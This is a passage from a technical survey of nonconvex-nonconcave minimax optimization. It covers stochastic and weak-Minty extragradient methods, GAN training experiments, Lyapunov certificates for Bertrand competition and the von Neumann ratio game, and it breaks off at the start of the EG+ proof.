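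Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023), in *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, correct the trial point instead. Their real step is αγ with a shrinking α, and the trial point is

z̄_k = z_k − γF̂(z_k, s_k) + (1 − α_k)[z̄_{k−1} − z_{k−1} + γF̂(z_{k−1}, s_k)],

where F̂(z, s) is the gradient computed on sample s. The bracket is an estimate of the error in the previous trial point. Let e_k be the distance vector from the noiseless trial point z_k − γF(z_k) to z̄_k. Then e_k equals (1 − α_k)e_{k−1} plus the difference between the noise at z_k and (1 − α_k) times the noise at z_{k−1}. Both noises come from the same sample, and the two points are close because the real steps are short, so they nearly cancel. The error in the trial point therefore dies out although γ never shrinks.

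The method needs a third gradient evaluation per iteration. It also requires evaluating the same sample at two points and assumes that the sampled gradients are Lipschitz on average. It works for every ρ < 1/(2L), as in the noiseless case. With α_k proportional to 1/√k, the expected squared residual at a randomly chosen iterate falls as 1/√k. With α_k proportional to 1/k, the last iterate converges almost surely, but the result gives no rate.

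The correction is necessary even on an easy problem. Pethick and colleagues test the uncorrected method, with projections, on f(x, y) = (x − 0.9)(y − 0.9) over the square [−1, 1]². It stops getting closer to the solution (0.9, 0.9) at a distance that depends on γ. The solution is close to the boundaries x = 1 and y = 1, so the projection cuts off errors on one side only, which biases the trial points even though F is linear.

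In *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*, Choudhury (2025) gives best-iterate guarantees for the optimistic method on weak Minty problems without assuming bounded variance. The guarantees still depend on the batch size.

### Results from 2026 that assume monotonicity

All the proofs above draw fresh samples for the trial and the real step. Reusing one sample for both is cheaper, and Yoon and Loizou (2026), in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, show that the choice can decide between convergence and divergence. In their example two samples are equally likely,

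(pI + (1 + q)J)z and (−pI + (1 − q)J)z,

where J is a quarter turn. The average is Jz, the field of xy with the players exchanged.

For small steps, the logarithm of the distance to the solution changes on average by η(γ − η/2)(p² − 1 − q²) per iteration with a shared sample and by −ηγ + η²(1 + q² − p²)/2 with independent samples. If the steps are equal, the shared version diverges when p² > 1 + q² and the independent version diverges when q² > 1 + p². A long enough trial step prevents the independent version from diverging for any p and q. When the shared version diverges, a longer trial step makes it diverge faster, because it increases the drift without changing its sign. Yoon and Loizou prove that this divergence happens almost surely under the double step sizes. Every monotone problem with a solution satisfies the Minty condition, so their counterexample also applies to the larger class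 of Minty problems, but their positive results do not carry over.

Last-iterate rates with noise have also improved, again for monotone operators only. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, analyze an anchored method that uses one sample per iteration:

z_{t+1} = projection of (1 − β_t)z_t + β_t z_0 − η_t F̂(z_t),

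with β_t of order 1/t and η_t of order t^(−3/4). The expected projected residual of the last iterate falls like t^(−1/4). The guarantee is "anytime", which means that the steps do not depend on a planned number of iterations. Two earlier papers from 2026 had reached only t^(−1/5) for the gap in constrained problems under that requirement. With two evaluations per iteration and a correction similar in spirit to that of Pethick and colleagues, the rate improves to t^(−1/2). No such rate can hold under the Minty condition alone, because zero noise is a special case and the plateau game already excludes it.

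### Extragradient steps in GAN training

Mertikopoulos and colleagues tested the extra step on 2018-era GANs. Their first data set consisted of points in the plane drawn from 16 Gaussian clusters on a 4 × 4 grid. The generator and the discriminator each had six fully connected layers of 384 units. They compared RMSprop and Adam, two standard optimizers that rescale each coordinate of the gradient, with an extragradient version of each. Over 20,000 iterations, the standard versions oscillated between clusters or collapsed onto a few of them, while the extragradient versions learned all 16.

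They then trained a Wasserstein GAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The generator had five layers and the discriminator eight, and training used batches of 64 images, a learning rate of 0.0001 and up to 200,000 iterations. They measured image quality by the Inception score (higher is better) and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images (lower is better). Averaged over eight runs on CIFAR-10, Adam with the extra step scored better on both measures after a warm-up and was more stable, while plain Adam tended to deteriorate late in training. The paper reports these scores only as curves. The extra step doubles the number of gradients computed per iteration, so a fair comparison would evaluate both methods after the same number of gradient computations.

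*Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (2020) studies lookahead, which runs an ordinary optimizer for several steps and then moves back to a point on the line between where it started and where it ended. On the objective xy, lookahead with two gradient descent-ascent steps of size h, followed by a move of a fraction α along that line, converges if α < 2/(h² + 4), because the line cuts across the circular path of the iterates. All the experiments used Adam, with 500,000 iterations and five runs per setting. The table gives the best FID reached, with the FID of an exponential moving average of the weights in brackets.

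| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates | 21.37 (16.92) | 15.63 (14.16) | 7.84 (6.83) |
| Extragradient | 18.49 (15.47) | 15.48 (14.15) | 4.08 (3.22) |
| Alternating with lookahead | 16.74 (13.98) | 14.37 (13.06) | 3.87 (3.28) |
| Extragradient with lookahead | 15.25 (14.68) | 14.53 (14.13) | 3.20 (3.16) |

Extragradient clearly helped on SVHN, helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 and made no difference on ImageNet, and it took twice the computing time per iteration. Lookahead with alternating updates did about as well as lookahead with extragradient in half the computing time. The same paper also tested the optimizers on a noisy bilinear game with 100 variables per player. Lookahead and a variance-reduced extragradient method converged, but ordinary extragradient did not, which fits the analysis of xy.

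Averaging lowered the FID in all twelve cases, although the Minty condition provides no guarantee for averaged iterates. The moving average gives old iterates little weight, so it mainly averages over a recent stretch of training, where it can cancel rotation around a nearby point.

Later GANs and diffusion models improved on these scores, lowering the FID on CIFAR-10 to about 2. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and train by plain minimization, have replaced GANs as the main approach to image generation. Adversarial losses are now used mostly as components, for example in training fast generators to imitate a slow diffusion model. The GAN experiments are still useful evidence of how minimax methods behave in large networks.

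### Do GANs satisfy the Minty condition?

Better scores from an extragradient step do not show that the Minty condition holds, because rotation alone would explain them, and rotation occurs in problems with and without a Minty solution. A direct test would be to save the weights z_k during a run that ends at z_K and compute ⟨F(z_k), z_k − z_K⟩ on a large batch. One clearly negative value would show that z_K is not a Minty solution. Nobody appears to have published this test for a full training run.

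Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, come closest to testing the Minty condition on GANs. They measure the "path-angle", which is the angle between the players' gradient field and the line from weights early in training to the best weights found, at points along that line. Between the two ends, the cosine of this angle has the same sign as the Minty product, up to a sign convention, but it covers only one line through a space with millions of dimensions. They were looking for rotation, and found it near the end points for several GANs on Gaussian mixtures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

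They also found that the end points are saddle points of the generator's own loss, not minima, even when the images are good. These trained networks are therefore not Minty solutions, because at a Minty solution each player's loss is at its global minimum with the other player held fixed.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested the same consequence experimentally. They trained three standard GANs on MNIST and CelebA for 200,000 generator iterations, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. In all six experiments, the generator's loss then fell quickly from the start and the images got worse. Neither result rules out a Minty solution elsewhere in weight space.

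For some GANs, however, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that there is no saddle point at all, and hence no Minty solution. The data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s > 1. The generator outputs az + u, where z is standard Gaussian noise and |a| ≤ 1, so it cannot spread its samples widely enough. In one dimension, with a Wasserstein discriminator D whose slope is at most 1, the argument is short:

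1. The discriminator maximizes the mean of D on data minus its mean on generated samples. The generated distribution is always the narrower one, so the two cumulative distribution functions cross exactly once, at some c. The best response is D(x) = |x − c| plus a constant.
2. Against that fixed D, the generator wants the mean of |az + u − c| to be large. This mean is convex in u and unbounded, so the generator can always gain by shifting its samples away.

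So no pair is stable. If instead s < 1 and the generator must have |a| ≥ 1, the sign of D flips, the generator does best at c, and u = 0 with a = 1 is an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove analogous results in higher dimensions for some other GANs, including the original one. When the generator can reproduce the data exactly, doing so forms a saddle point with a constant discriminator, but they argue that regularized networks cannot reproduce the data exactly in practice.

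As a substitute, they propose the proximal equilibrium, a saddle point of a modified objective in which the discriminator may first improve itself, subject to a penalty that grows with how far it moves. They prove that a Wasserstein GAN has such an equilibrium at its optimal generator. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes proximal equilibria as a spectrum between the saddle point, where the penalty for moving is prohibitive, and the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the generator commits first and the discriminator responds freely.

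A symmetry of neural networks makes the global condition implausible even where a saddle point exists. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, changes neither f nor any distance between weight vectors, so it turns one Minty solution into another. Minty solutions form a convex set, so the average over all swaps is also a Minty solution, and at that average all hidden units in a layer are identical. Each hidden layer of the generator then computes only a single number, so the generator's outputs all lie on one curve. This generator and its discriminator would have to form a saddle point, but they do not if some full-width discriminator distinguishes the generator's outputs from real images better than a discriminator with a single distinct unit per layer.

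The argument does not rule out a Minty inequality that holds only locally, in a ball around a trained solution that is too small to contain the solution's swapped copies. With exact gradients, the extragradient proof needs only this local inequality if the run starts close enough to the solution. With noisy gradients, the local inequality guarantees less, because one large error can move the iterate out of the ball.

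## Two games where learning converges although the condition fails

Learning can converge even when a game violates the Minty condition. One example is a quadratic game with no saddle point. Another is a model of price competition in which gradient learning converges to an equilibrium, although the Minty inequality fails arbitrarily close to that equilibrium.

### No Minty solution without a saddle point

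Every Minty solution (x*, y*) is a global saddle point, as shown earlier, and therefore

min over x of max over y of f ≤ max over y of f(x*, y) = f(x*, y*) = min over x of f(x, y*) ≤ max over y of min over x of f.

The opposite inequality holds for every function, because a player never does worse by moving second. The two values are therefore equal when the Minty condition holds, so the condition fails in every game where the order of moves matters.

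Take f(x, y) = (x − y)² on the square [−1, 1]². The minimizing player x wants to be close to y, and the maximizing player y wants to be far from x. If x moves first, its best choice is 0 and the value is 1. If y moves first, x matches it and the value is 0. There is therefore no saddle point, and hence no Minty solution. The operator is F(z) = 2(x − y)·(1, 1), so both players move in the same direction at the same speed until y reaches the boundary. From a start with x > y, they end at (−1, −1). That point is stationary, but the maximizing player could raise f from 0 to 4 by jumping to y = 1.

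### A quadratic game without a saddle point

Convergence can also be worth having when there is no saddle point. Consider

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²

with one real number for each player and no constraints. For a given x, the best reply of the maximizing player is y = x, which leaves x²/2. So x = 0 solves the min-max problem, with reply y = 0. But the origin is not a saddle point, because f(x, 0) = −x²/2, and against a fixed y = 0 the minimizing player gains by moving in either direction. Accordingly

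F(z) = (−x + 2y, −2x + 2y) and ⟨F(z), z⟩ = 2y² − x²,

which is negative at (1, 0). If y had to move first, x could push f to −∞.

Gradient descent-ascent converges to the origin anyway. The matrix of F has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 1.32i, with squared modulus 2, so a step of size γ multiplies the squared modulus of each mode by 1 − γ + 2γ², which is below 1 for every γ < 0.5. Extragradient also converges, for example at γ = 0.25, where each step multiplies the modulus of each mode by 0.82.

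The weak Minty condition, which allows a violation of up to ρ‖F(z)‖², does not explain this convergence. The condition holds here only for ρ ≥ 0.5, because ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −2 and ‖F(z)‖² = 4 at z = (2, 1). That is above the usual limit of 1/(2L), which is about 0.14 since L ≈ 3.56.

What does explain it is a different measure of distance. Let

V(x, y) = 2x² − 3xy + 2y²,

which is positive everywhere except at the origin. A short calculation gives ⟨∇V(z), F(z)⟩ = V(z), and one step of gradient descent-ascent multiplies V by exactly 1 − γ + 2γ². With γ = 0.25 and a start at (1, 0), the run looks like this:

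| Step | (x, y) | Euclidean distance to 0 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (1.25, 0.5) | 1.35 | 1.75 |
| 3 | (1.20, 1.09) | 1.63 | 1.34 |
| 6 | (0.25, 0.84) | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The Euclidean distance grows for three steps before it falls, while V falls by 12.5% at every step. In the coordinates u = 2x − 1.5y and v = 1.32y, the iteration is the same as gradient descent-ascent on u²/4 + 1.32uv − v²/4, which is convex in u and concave in v. Because u mixes the two players' variables, changing the units of either player's variable alone would not reveal this convex-concave structure.

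Convergence also depends on the players' relative speed. If x takes steps r times as long as those of y, the trace of the scaled matrix is 2 − r, and for r > 2 the players spiral outwards however small the steps are. Under the Minty condition this could not happen in the small-step limit, because the quantity ‖x − x*‖²/r + ‖y − y*‖² would never grow. Dividing by r cancels the change of speed.

### Local minimax points

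The origin of the quadratic game is a solution for a minimizing player who expects a reply. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan turned this idea into a local definition in 2020. In the form given by Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, a point (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if, for all small δ and all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over y′ within h(δ) of y*,

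where h(δ) goes to 0 with δ. The first inequality says that y* is a local best reply to x*. The second says that if x moves away a little, some nearby reply makes the move unprofitable. Every saddle point qualifies.

Second derivatives settle most cases. A stationary point is a local minimax point if ∇²yy f is negative definite and

∇²xx f − ∇²xy f (∇²yy f)⁻¹ ∇²yx f

is positive definite. This matrix is the curvature that x sees after y has replied. In the quadratic game ∇²yy f = −2 and the curvature after the reply is −1 + 2 = 1, the second derivative of x²/2.

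An algorithm for finding such points should let y move faster than x, so that y stays near its best response to x. Two-timescale gradient descent-ascent does this by dividing the step size of x by a factor τ. Fiez and Ratliff, whom Chae and colleagues cite, proved that if ∇²yy f is invertible, a stationary point satisfies the two second-order conditions exactly when the method is stable there for every sufficiently large τ.

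The game xy falls outside this theorem because its ∇²yy f is zero. The scaled matrix has eigenvalues ±i/√τ, so gradient descent-ascent moves away from the origin for every τ. Chae and colleagues therefore apply the same scaling to both steps of extragradient, which makes the origin stable. They also relax the curvature test when ∇²yy f is singular. The curvature after y's reply must be nonnegative only along directions of x that give y no first-order gain in a flat direction. Where y has such a gain, its reply can make the move worse for x, whatever the curvature in x. Every direction of x in the game xy gives y such a gain, so the game passes the test.

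They prove that two-timescale extragradient, with step below 0.62/L and τ large enough, converges to a point that clearly fails the test only from a set of starting points with measure zero. Points that pass the test are stable for steps close enough to 1/L, under additional conditions on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. How large τ must be depends on the point and is not known in advance.

### Bayesian Bertrand competition

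The Minty condition fails in the quadratic game because there is no saddle point. In *Stability Beyond Minty*, Höhener and Bichler (2026) study a Bertrand competition game that has an equilibrium but still fails the condition. In this game, n firms sell the same good, and the one with the lowest price serves the whole market. Each firm knows its own unit cost c, between 0 and 1, but not its rivals' costs. A strategy β sets a price β(c) for each possible cost c. A firm that wins at price p sells (1 − p)^s units and earns (1 − p)^s(p − c). Costs are independent, and each exceeds c with probability (1 − c)^ℓ.

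The game has n players and is not zero-sum, so F now collects the negative gradients of the firms' profits. It has one symmetric equilibrium within the class of strategies that the paper admits:

β*(c) = 1 − r(1 − c), with r = α/(α + 1) and α = ℓ(n − 1) + s.

For two firms with uniform costs and a fixed quantity sold (ℓ = 1, s = 0), r is ½ and each firm sets its price halfway between its cost and 1.

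Höhener and Bichler prove that the Minty inequality fails in every neighborhood of this equilibrium. It fails because sellers have a strong incentive to undercut where their rivals' price function is nearly flat. Rivals with many different costs charge nearly the same price there, so a small price cut beats many of them. The incentive to cut is proportional to 1/β′(c).

Now lower the prices of the firms with the cheapest costs a little. In the two-firm case, give β slope ¼ for costs between 0 and ε and slope ¾ between ε and 2ε, and leave it at β* beyond that. Prices on this stretch lie below equilibrium by at most ε/4. The flat half pushes them further down, away from equilibrium, and the steep half pushes them back up. The push down is stronger because 1/β′ rises faster on the flat side than it falls on the steep side. Working out the integrals gives a Minty product of

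−ε²(3 − 5ε)/36,

which is negative for every ε up to ½. "Close" has a particular meaning here. The average difference in price and in slope goes to zero with ε, but the slope keeps differing by ¼ on a shrinking stretch of costs.

### A weighted distance that works

A computer can handle only finitely many parameters, so Höhener and Bichler divide the range of costs into m equal segments. The parameters are the slopes x_1, …, x_m of the price function on these segments, each at least some small δ. Every such function has price 1 at cost 1, and all slopes equal r at the equilibrium. They prove that the Minty condition still fails if δ is small enough and m reaches a threshold, which is at most the larger of 2 and α. The price function they construct to violate the condition is almost flat on the first segment and need not be near the equilibrium.

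The smallest case is simple enough to solve by hand. With two firms, uniform costs, s = 0 and m = 2, write p = x_1 − ½ and q = x_2 − ½ for the deviations from equilibrium. The integrals for the gradient reduce to

F(x) = (1/48)·((7p + 3q)/x_1, (12p + 6q)/x_1 + 4q/x_2),

so the Minty product is

⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ = (1/48)·((7p² + 15pq + 6q²)/x_1 + 4q²/x_2).

The form 7p² + 15pq + 6q² can be positive or negative, and dividing by a small x_1 magnifies its value. At x = (0.1, 1) the product is −0.058. Firms with costs below ½ then charge between 0.45 and 0.50, and the others charge exactly their cost. If learning starts there, the Euclidean distance to the equilibrium increases at first.

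Give the first slope twice the weight and the problem disappears. For L(x) = 2p² + q², the exact flow gives

dL/dt = −(1/24)·((14p² + 18pq + 6q²)/x_1 + 4q²/x_2).

The form 14p² + 18pq + 6q² is positive unless p = q = 0, since 18² = 324 is less than 4·14·6 = 336. So L falls wherever learning starts, and one can check that projection at the edges of the feasible set never raises it. Gradient learning therefore converges to the equilibrium from every starting point, although the game violates the Minty condition.

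A function with these properties is a Lyapunov function. For larger cases, Höhener and Bichler search by computer for a polynomial one. The polynomial must be positive away from equilibrium, decrease along the learning dynamics at a prescribed rate, and not increase when a constraint cuts the step short. They verify each inequality on the whole feasible set by writing the expression as a combination of squares and constraint functions, all of which are nonnegative there. Finding such a combination is a semidefinite program.

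If the program has an exact solution, the continuous dynamics converge to the equilibrium from every starting point. The corresponding learning rule then converges with probability 1, even with persistent gradient noise, as long as the noise has mean zero and suitably bounded moments and the steps shrink like n^(−a) with ½ < a ≤ 1. The rule uses a single gradient step and needs no look-ahead because L strictly decreases, much as the distance does in strictly coherent games.

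The study covers two to four firms, three cost distributions, three demand curves and two to four segments, giving 81 games. It pairs each game with three learning rules (projected gradient steps and two kinds of mirror descent), for 243 systems in total.

- The solver reported a feasible Lyapunov function for all 243.
- In 37 of the 81 games, or 111 systems, exact rational arithmetic confirms a violation of the Minty inequality at δ = 1/250. For the other 44 games the test is inconclusive.
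- The function was quadratic in 205 systems, including all 81 with projected gradient steps. The other 38 needed degree four or six, nearly all of them under the mirror descent rule based on logarithms.
- The average degree was 2.38 both in systems with a confirmed violation and in the rest.

These come from a floating-point solver, and the paper calls them numerical candidates rather than proofs. In six systems the required rate of decrease was rounded to zero, so even an exact solution would show only that L does not rise. In another 15 the rate is positive but below 10⁻⁵, where rounding errors matter most. The two-segment calculation above is exact, but it covers only one game and one learning rule.

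The result is also limited because all firms share one parameter vector, so it concerns a procedure for computing an equilibrium, not firms that learn independently. Each certificate holds for a fixed number of segments and does not cover the original game over all price functions, where the local violation occurs. The largest program had 181,800 variables, and the study used at most four segments, apart from three trial runs with five.

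In both games the Minty inequality fails because it requires one particular measure of progress never to grow under the exact flow. That measure is the Euclidean distance to z* or, for mirror descent, the matching Bregman divergence. V and L are squared distances with different weights, and they fall where the Euclidean distance rises. The unweighted distance has no special role in the dynamics, but an analyst can write it down without knowing the game.

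### Two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequalities

Function values can replace distances altogether. Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, assume that a saddle point exists and that each player's gradient is large whenever that player could still gain a lot:

‖∇x f(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ₁(f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)),

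‖∇y f(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ₂(max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y)).

Every stationary point is then a saddle point. The convergence proof uses the quantity g(x) − g* + (g(x) − f(x, y))/10, where g(x) is the maximum of f(x, y) over y and g* is the minimum of g. Each iteration of alternating gradient descent-ascent, which updates y using the new x, multiplies this quantity by at most 1 − μ₁μ₂²/(36l³), where l is a Lipschitz constant of the gradients. The step size is μ₂²/(18l³) for x and 1/l for y, so x may have to move far more slowly than y. *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics for Solving Nonconvex Min-Max Problems* (2021) proves exponential convergence for the continuous-time version, and *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) applies the condition to games between neural networks.

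This condition and Minty's overlap without either containing the other. The example that Yang and colleagues plot, x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y, satisfies both. The game xy satisfies only Minty's, since min over x of xy is −∞ for y ≠ 0. For the other direction, take

f(x, y) = φ(x)²/2 + 4φ(x)y − y²/2 with φ(x) = 2x + sin x.

Both inequalities hold with μ₁ = μ₂ = 1 because φ′ is at least 1, and the origin is the only saddle point. But at (π, 2π) the Minty product is 10π² − 12π² = −2π². The game is convex-concave in φ(x) and y, and bending the scale of one player's variable is enough to destroy the Minty inequality. (The gradient here is Lipschitz on bounded regions but not on the whole plane, as the theorem requires.)

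### Interaction dominance

Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, use the coupling between the players instead. Their method is the implicit one that steps along the gradient at the next point, z⁺ = z − F(z⁺)/ω. The weight ω must exceed the worst negative curvature of either player, so that each step has a unique solution. For one variable per player, interaction dominance requires, for some α > 0,

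f_xx + f_xy²/(ω − f_yy) ≥ α and −f_yy + f_xy²/(ω + f_xx) ≥ α

at every point, where subscripts denote second derivatives. Strong coupling f_xy can thus outweigh curvature of the wrong sign. They prove that a damped version, which moves only part of the way to z⁺, then converges geometrically to the unique stationary point from every start.

The proof replaces f with its saddle envelope, a smoothed function with the same stationary points. A damped implicit step on f is an ordinary gradient descent-ascent step on the envelope. Interaction dominance makes the envelope strongly convex-concave. *On the Linear Convergence of Extra-Gradient Methods for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2022) lists a convex-concave envelope and dominance with α ≥ 0 as equivalent conditions.

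There is a direct link to the weak Minty condition. Since the envelope's operator at z is F(z⁺), a convex-concave envelope gives ⟨F(z⁺), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0. Substituting z = z⁺ + F(z⁺)/ω turns this into

⟨F(z⁺), z⁺ − z*⟩ ≥ −‖F(z⁺)‖²/ω,

which is a weak Minty inequality with ρ = 1/ω. The quadratic game satisfies interaction dominance for 1 < ω < 2, and at the upper end 1/ω is 0.5, exactly the constant computed earlier. The implicit method can therefore handle a violation that is too large for the extragradient theorems, but it has to solve a small minimax problem at every step.

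The damped method can converge to a poor solution. For f = −x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2 and ω = 3, it converges to the origin if each step covers less than 80% of the distance to z⁺. At the origin, which is not a local minimax point, each player's choice is the worst possible one against the other's fixed choice. Gradient descent-ascent moves away from the origin.

### The case for a global condition

Grimmer and colleagues object that theory built on the Minty or Polyak-Łojasiewicz conditions presupposes a globally attractive solution, so it cannot describe local solutions or cycling. This is true, but from a user's point of view a guarantee that holds from every start is the main attraction. An eigenvalue test does not provide one. Add −x⁴/4 to the quadratic game:

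f(x, y) = −x²/2 − x⁴/4 + 2xy − y².

The eigenvalues at the origin are still 0.5 ± 1.32i, and trajectories that start nearby still converge. But under the exact flow from (2, 0), the difference x − y grows at the rate x³ − x, so y stays below x, and x goes to infinity in finite time. The test worked globally in the original game only because F was linear.

The results of Chae and colleagues have the same limitation. Their stability results are local, and they assume the Minty condition, convergence of the iterates and some nondegeneracy to show that the iterates reach local minimax points from almost every starting point. Their worked example for this step is a convex-concave quadratic.

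The reply is weaker against the other conditions in this section, since Lyapunov functions, two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequalities and interaction dominance all give global results too. But they require the user to know or do more. Under the Minty condition, extragradient needs only L to set its step size, and the bound 2L‖z_0 − z*‖/√(K + 1) on the best residual has the same form in any dimension. The step sizes of Yang and colleagues also depend on μ₂, the implicit method needs an inner solver, and the Bertrand certificates require a new computation for every game and already strain the solver at five variables.

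## The von Neumann ratio game and the weak Minty condition

In the Bertrand game, each proof of convergence needed its own distance function. The ratio game led to a simpler fix, which keeps the ordinary distance and a single inequality at z* but lets the inequality fail by a limited amount.

John von Neumann described the ratio game in 1945. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a very simple example of reinforcement learning between two opponents. In every round the first player picks an action a and the second an action b. The first player pays R_ab to the second, and the game stops with probability S_ab. If the players choose with fixed probabilities x and y, a round costs the first player xᵀRy on average, and the game lasts 1/(xᵀSy) rounds on average. The expected total payment is

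V(x, y) = (xᵀRy)/(xᵀSy),

which the first player minimizes and the second maximizes.

Their concrete instance has two actions per player. The rows of R are (−1, ε) and (−ε, 0), and the rows of S are (s, s) and (1, 1), with 0 < ε < (1 − s)/(2s) and 0 < s < 1. Only the first player's action affects when the game stops. With s = ½ and ε = 0.49, and with p and q for the probabilities that the players choose their first actions,

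V = (−pq + 0.49(p − q))/(1 − p/2),

F = ((0.49 − 1.245q)/(1 − p/2)², (p + 0.49)/(1 − p/2)).

The second component of F is always positive, so the second player lowers q wherever the players stand. At q = 0 the first component is positive too, so the first player then lowers p. The only equilibrium is p = q = 0, which makes it the only possible Minty solution. There the inner product is

⟨F(z), z⟩ = (0.49(p + q − pq) − p²q/2)/(1 − p/2)².

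At p = q = 1 this equals −0.04, so the Minty condition fails. The violation occurs only in a tiny corner of the square, with p above 0.98 and q above 0.97.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich started extragradient in this corner with a step size of 0.01, and it converged to the equilibrium. But this instance is an easy test. Even projected gradient descent-ascent solves it in finitely many steps with any step size, because q falls by at least 0.49γ per step until it reaches 0, and then p does the same. In their harder second experiment, a randomly generated ratio game, the Minty inequality fails arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Extragradient still converged, but more slowly and with oscillations.

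They left open whether extragradient with a constant step size converges in the last iterate on every ratio game whose stopping probability stays above some positive bound. Their theorem covers a different method, in which the second player learns much faster than the first. For accuracy δ, the step sizes are of order δ⁸ for the first player and δ⁴ for the second, and the guarantee applies to the first player's policy at a randomly chosen iteration.

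### Unequal weights on the two players

A short calculation shows why the inequality fails here. Write s for the vector of stopping probabilities, (½, 1) in the example. Differentiating V gives

⟨∇x V, x − x*⟩ = (x*ᵀs/xᵀs)·(V(x, y) − V(x*, y)),

−⟨∇y V, y − y*⟩ = V(x, y*) − V(x, y).

If the factor x*ᵀs/xᵀs were 1, adding the two lines would cancel V(x, y) and leave V(x, y*) − V(x*, y), which is nonnegative because (x*, y*) is a saddle point. But the factor is 2 at the corner p = q = 1, and the sum there is 2(−2 + 0.49) + (0.98 + 2) = −0.04.

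Multiplying the first player's part of F by xᵀs/x*ᵀs therefore repairs the inequality on the whole square. In *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) turn this into a generalized Minty property, in which each player's part of F can have a positive weight with one factor that depends on the current point and another that depends on z*. They prove that the optimistic gradient method reaches a δ-approximate equilibrium in O(1/δ²) iterations. The result extends to games with many states and many players if a single player controls the transitions and the game has an equilibrium-collapse property, which every two-player zero-sum game has.

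The restriction to one controller matters because the definition requires the first player's factor to split into a factor for the current point and a factor for z*. If both players affect the stopping probability, the first player's factor becomes x*ᵀSy/xᵀSy, which does not split this way.

### The weak Minty condition

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan introduced a relaxation that needs no weights. The weak Minty condition requires a stationary point z* and a number ρ ≥ 0 with

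⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² for all z.

When ρ = 0, this is the Minty inequality. When ρ > 0, the players may move away from z*, but z* can lie at most ρ‖F(z)‖ behind them, measured along F(z), so the condition allows little violation where F is small.

Papers define the constant ρ differently. Diakonikolas and colleagues use ρ/2 where this section uses ρ, so their limit of 1/(4L) becomes 1/(8L) here. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, use +ρ where this section uses −ρ and let ρ be negative, so their condition ρ > −1/(2L) becomes ρ < 1/(2L) here.

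In the ratio game with ε = 0.49, the largest violation relative to ‖F‖² occurs at the corner, where ‖F‖² = 18. The condition therefore holds with ρ = 0.04/18 ≈ 0.0022. F has Lipschitz constant L ≈ 8.8 on the square, so ρL is about 0.02, which is well within even the first range that Diakonikolas and colleagues proved.

Negative comonotonicity, the two-point version of the condition, does not hold with any useful constant. Diakonikolas and colleagues name the points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.3) as a pair where it fails. A calculation confirms this if the coordinates are the probabilities of the second actions, so that the points are (0.9, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.7) in terms of p and q. For this pair, ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ = −0.55 and ‖F(z) − F(w)‖² = 3.72. The two-point condition therefore requires ρ ≥ 0.149, which is about 1.3/L, and no convergence theorem in this section covers ρ as large as 1/L.

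The game is less favorable in general than it is at ε = 0.49. At ε = 0.1 the violation is larger, and the condition requires ρ ≈ 0.089. Since L ≈ 9.5, this gives ρL ≈ 0.84, which is outside the range ρL < ½ covered by extragradient theory. The argument that both players move to the equilibrium still works.

In another ratio game the relaxation does more. The quasiconvex-concave counterexample from the opening section, (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/(3 − 2p), is a ratio game up to scaling. With u = p − ½ and v = q − ½, its Minty product is

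⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ = 2u²v/(1 − u)²,

which is negative for every v < 0 with u ≠ 0, however close to the solution. But the violation is cubic in the distance, while ‖F‖² is quadratic. Within 0.2 of the solution, the weak condition holds with ρ ≤ 0.1 and L ≤ 4.0, so ρL is at most about 0.4. This is enough for the method described next to converge from every start within 0.1 of the solution.

More generally, the weak Minty condition holds with ρ = κ/μ² whenever the Minty product is at least −κ‖z − z*‖² and F is steep enough that ‖F(z)‖ ≥ μ‖z − z*‖. Gorbunov, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence of Proximal Point and Extragradient-Based Methods Beyond Monotonicity*, point out that Lipschitz continuity alone gives κ = L. But μ is at most L, so the resulting ρ = L/μ² is at least 1/L, which is too large for the theorems. Getting a small enough ρ requires κ to be much smaller than L.

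### Extragradient with a shorter real step

The method for this class, which Diakonikolas and colleagues call EG+, is extragradient with a shorter real step:

- z̄ = z − γF(z)
- z⁺ = z − αγF(z̄), with 0 < α ≤ 1

The proof follows the one for the Minty condition. Expanding the square gives

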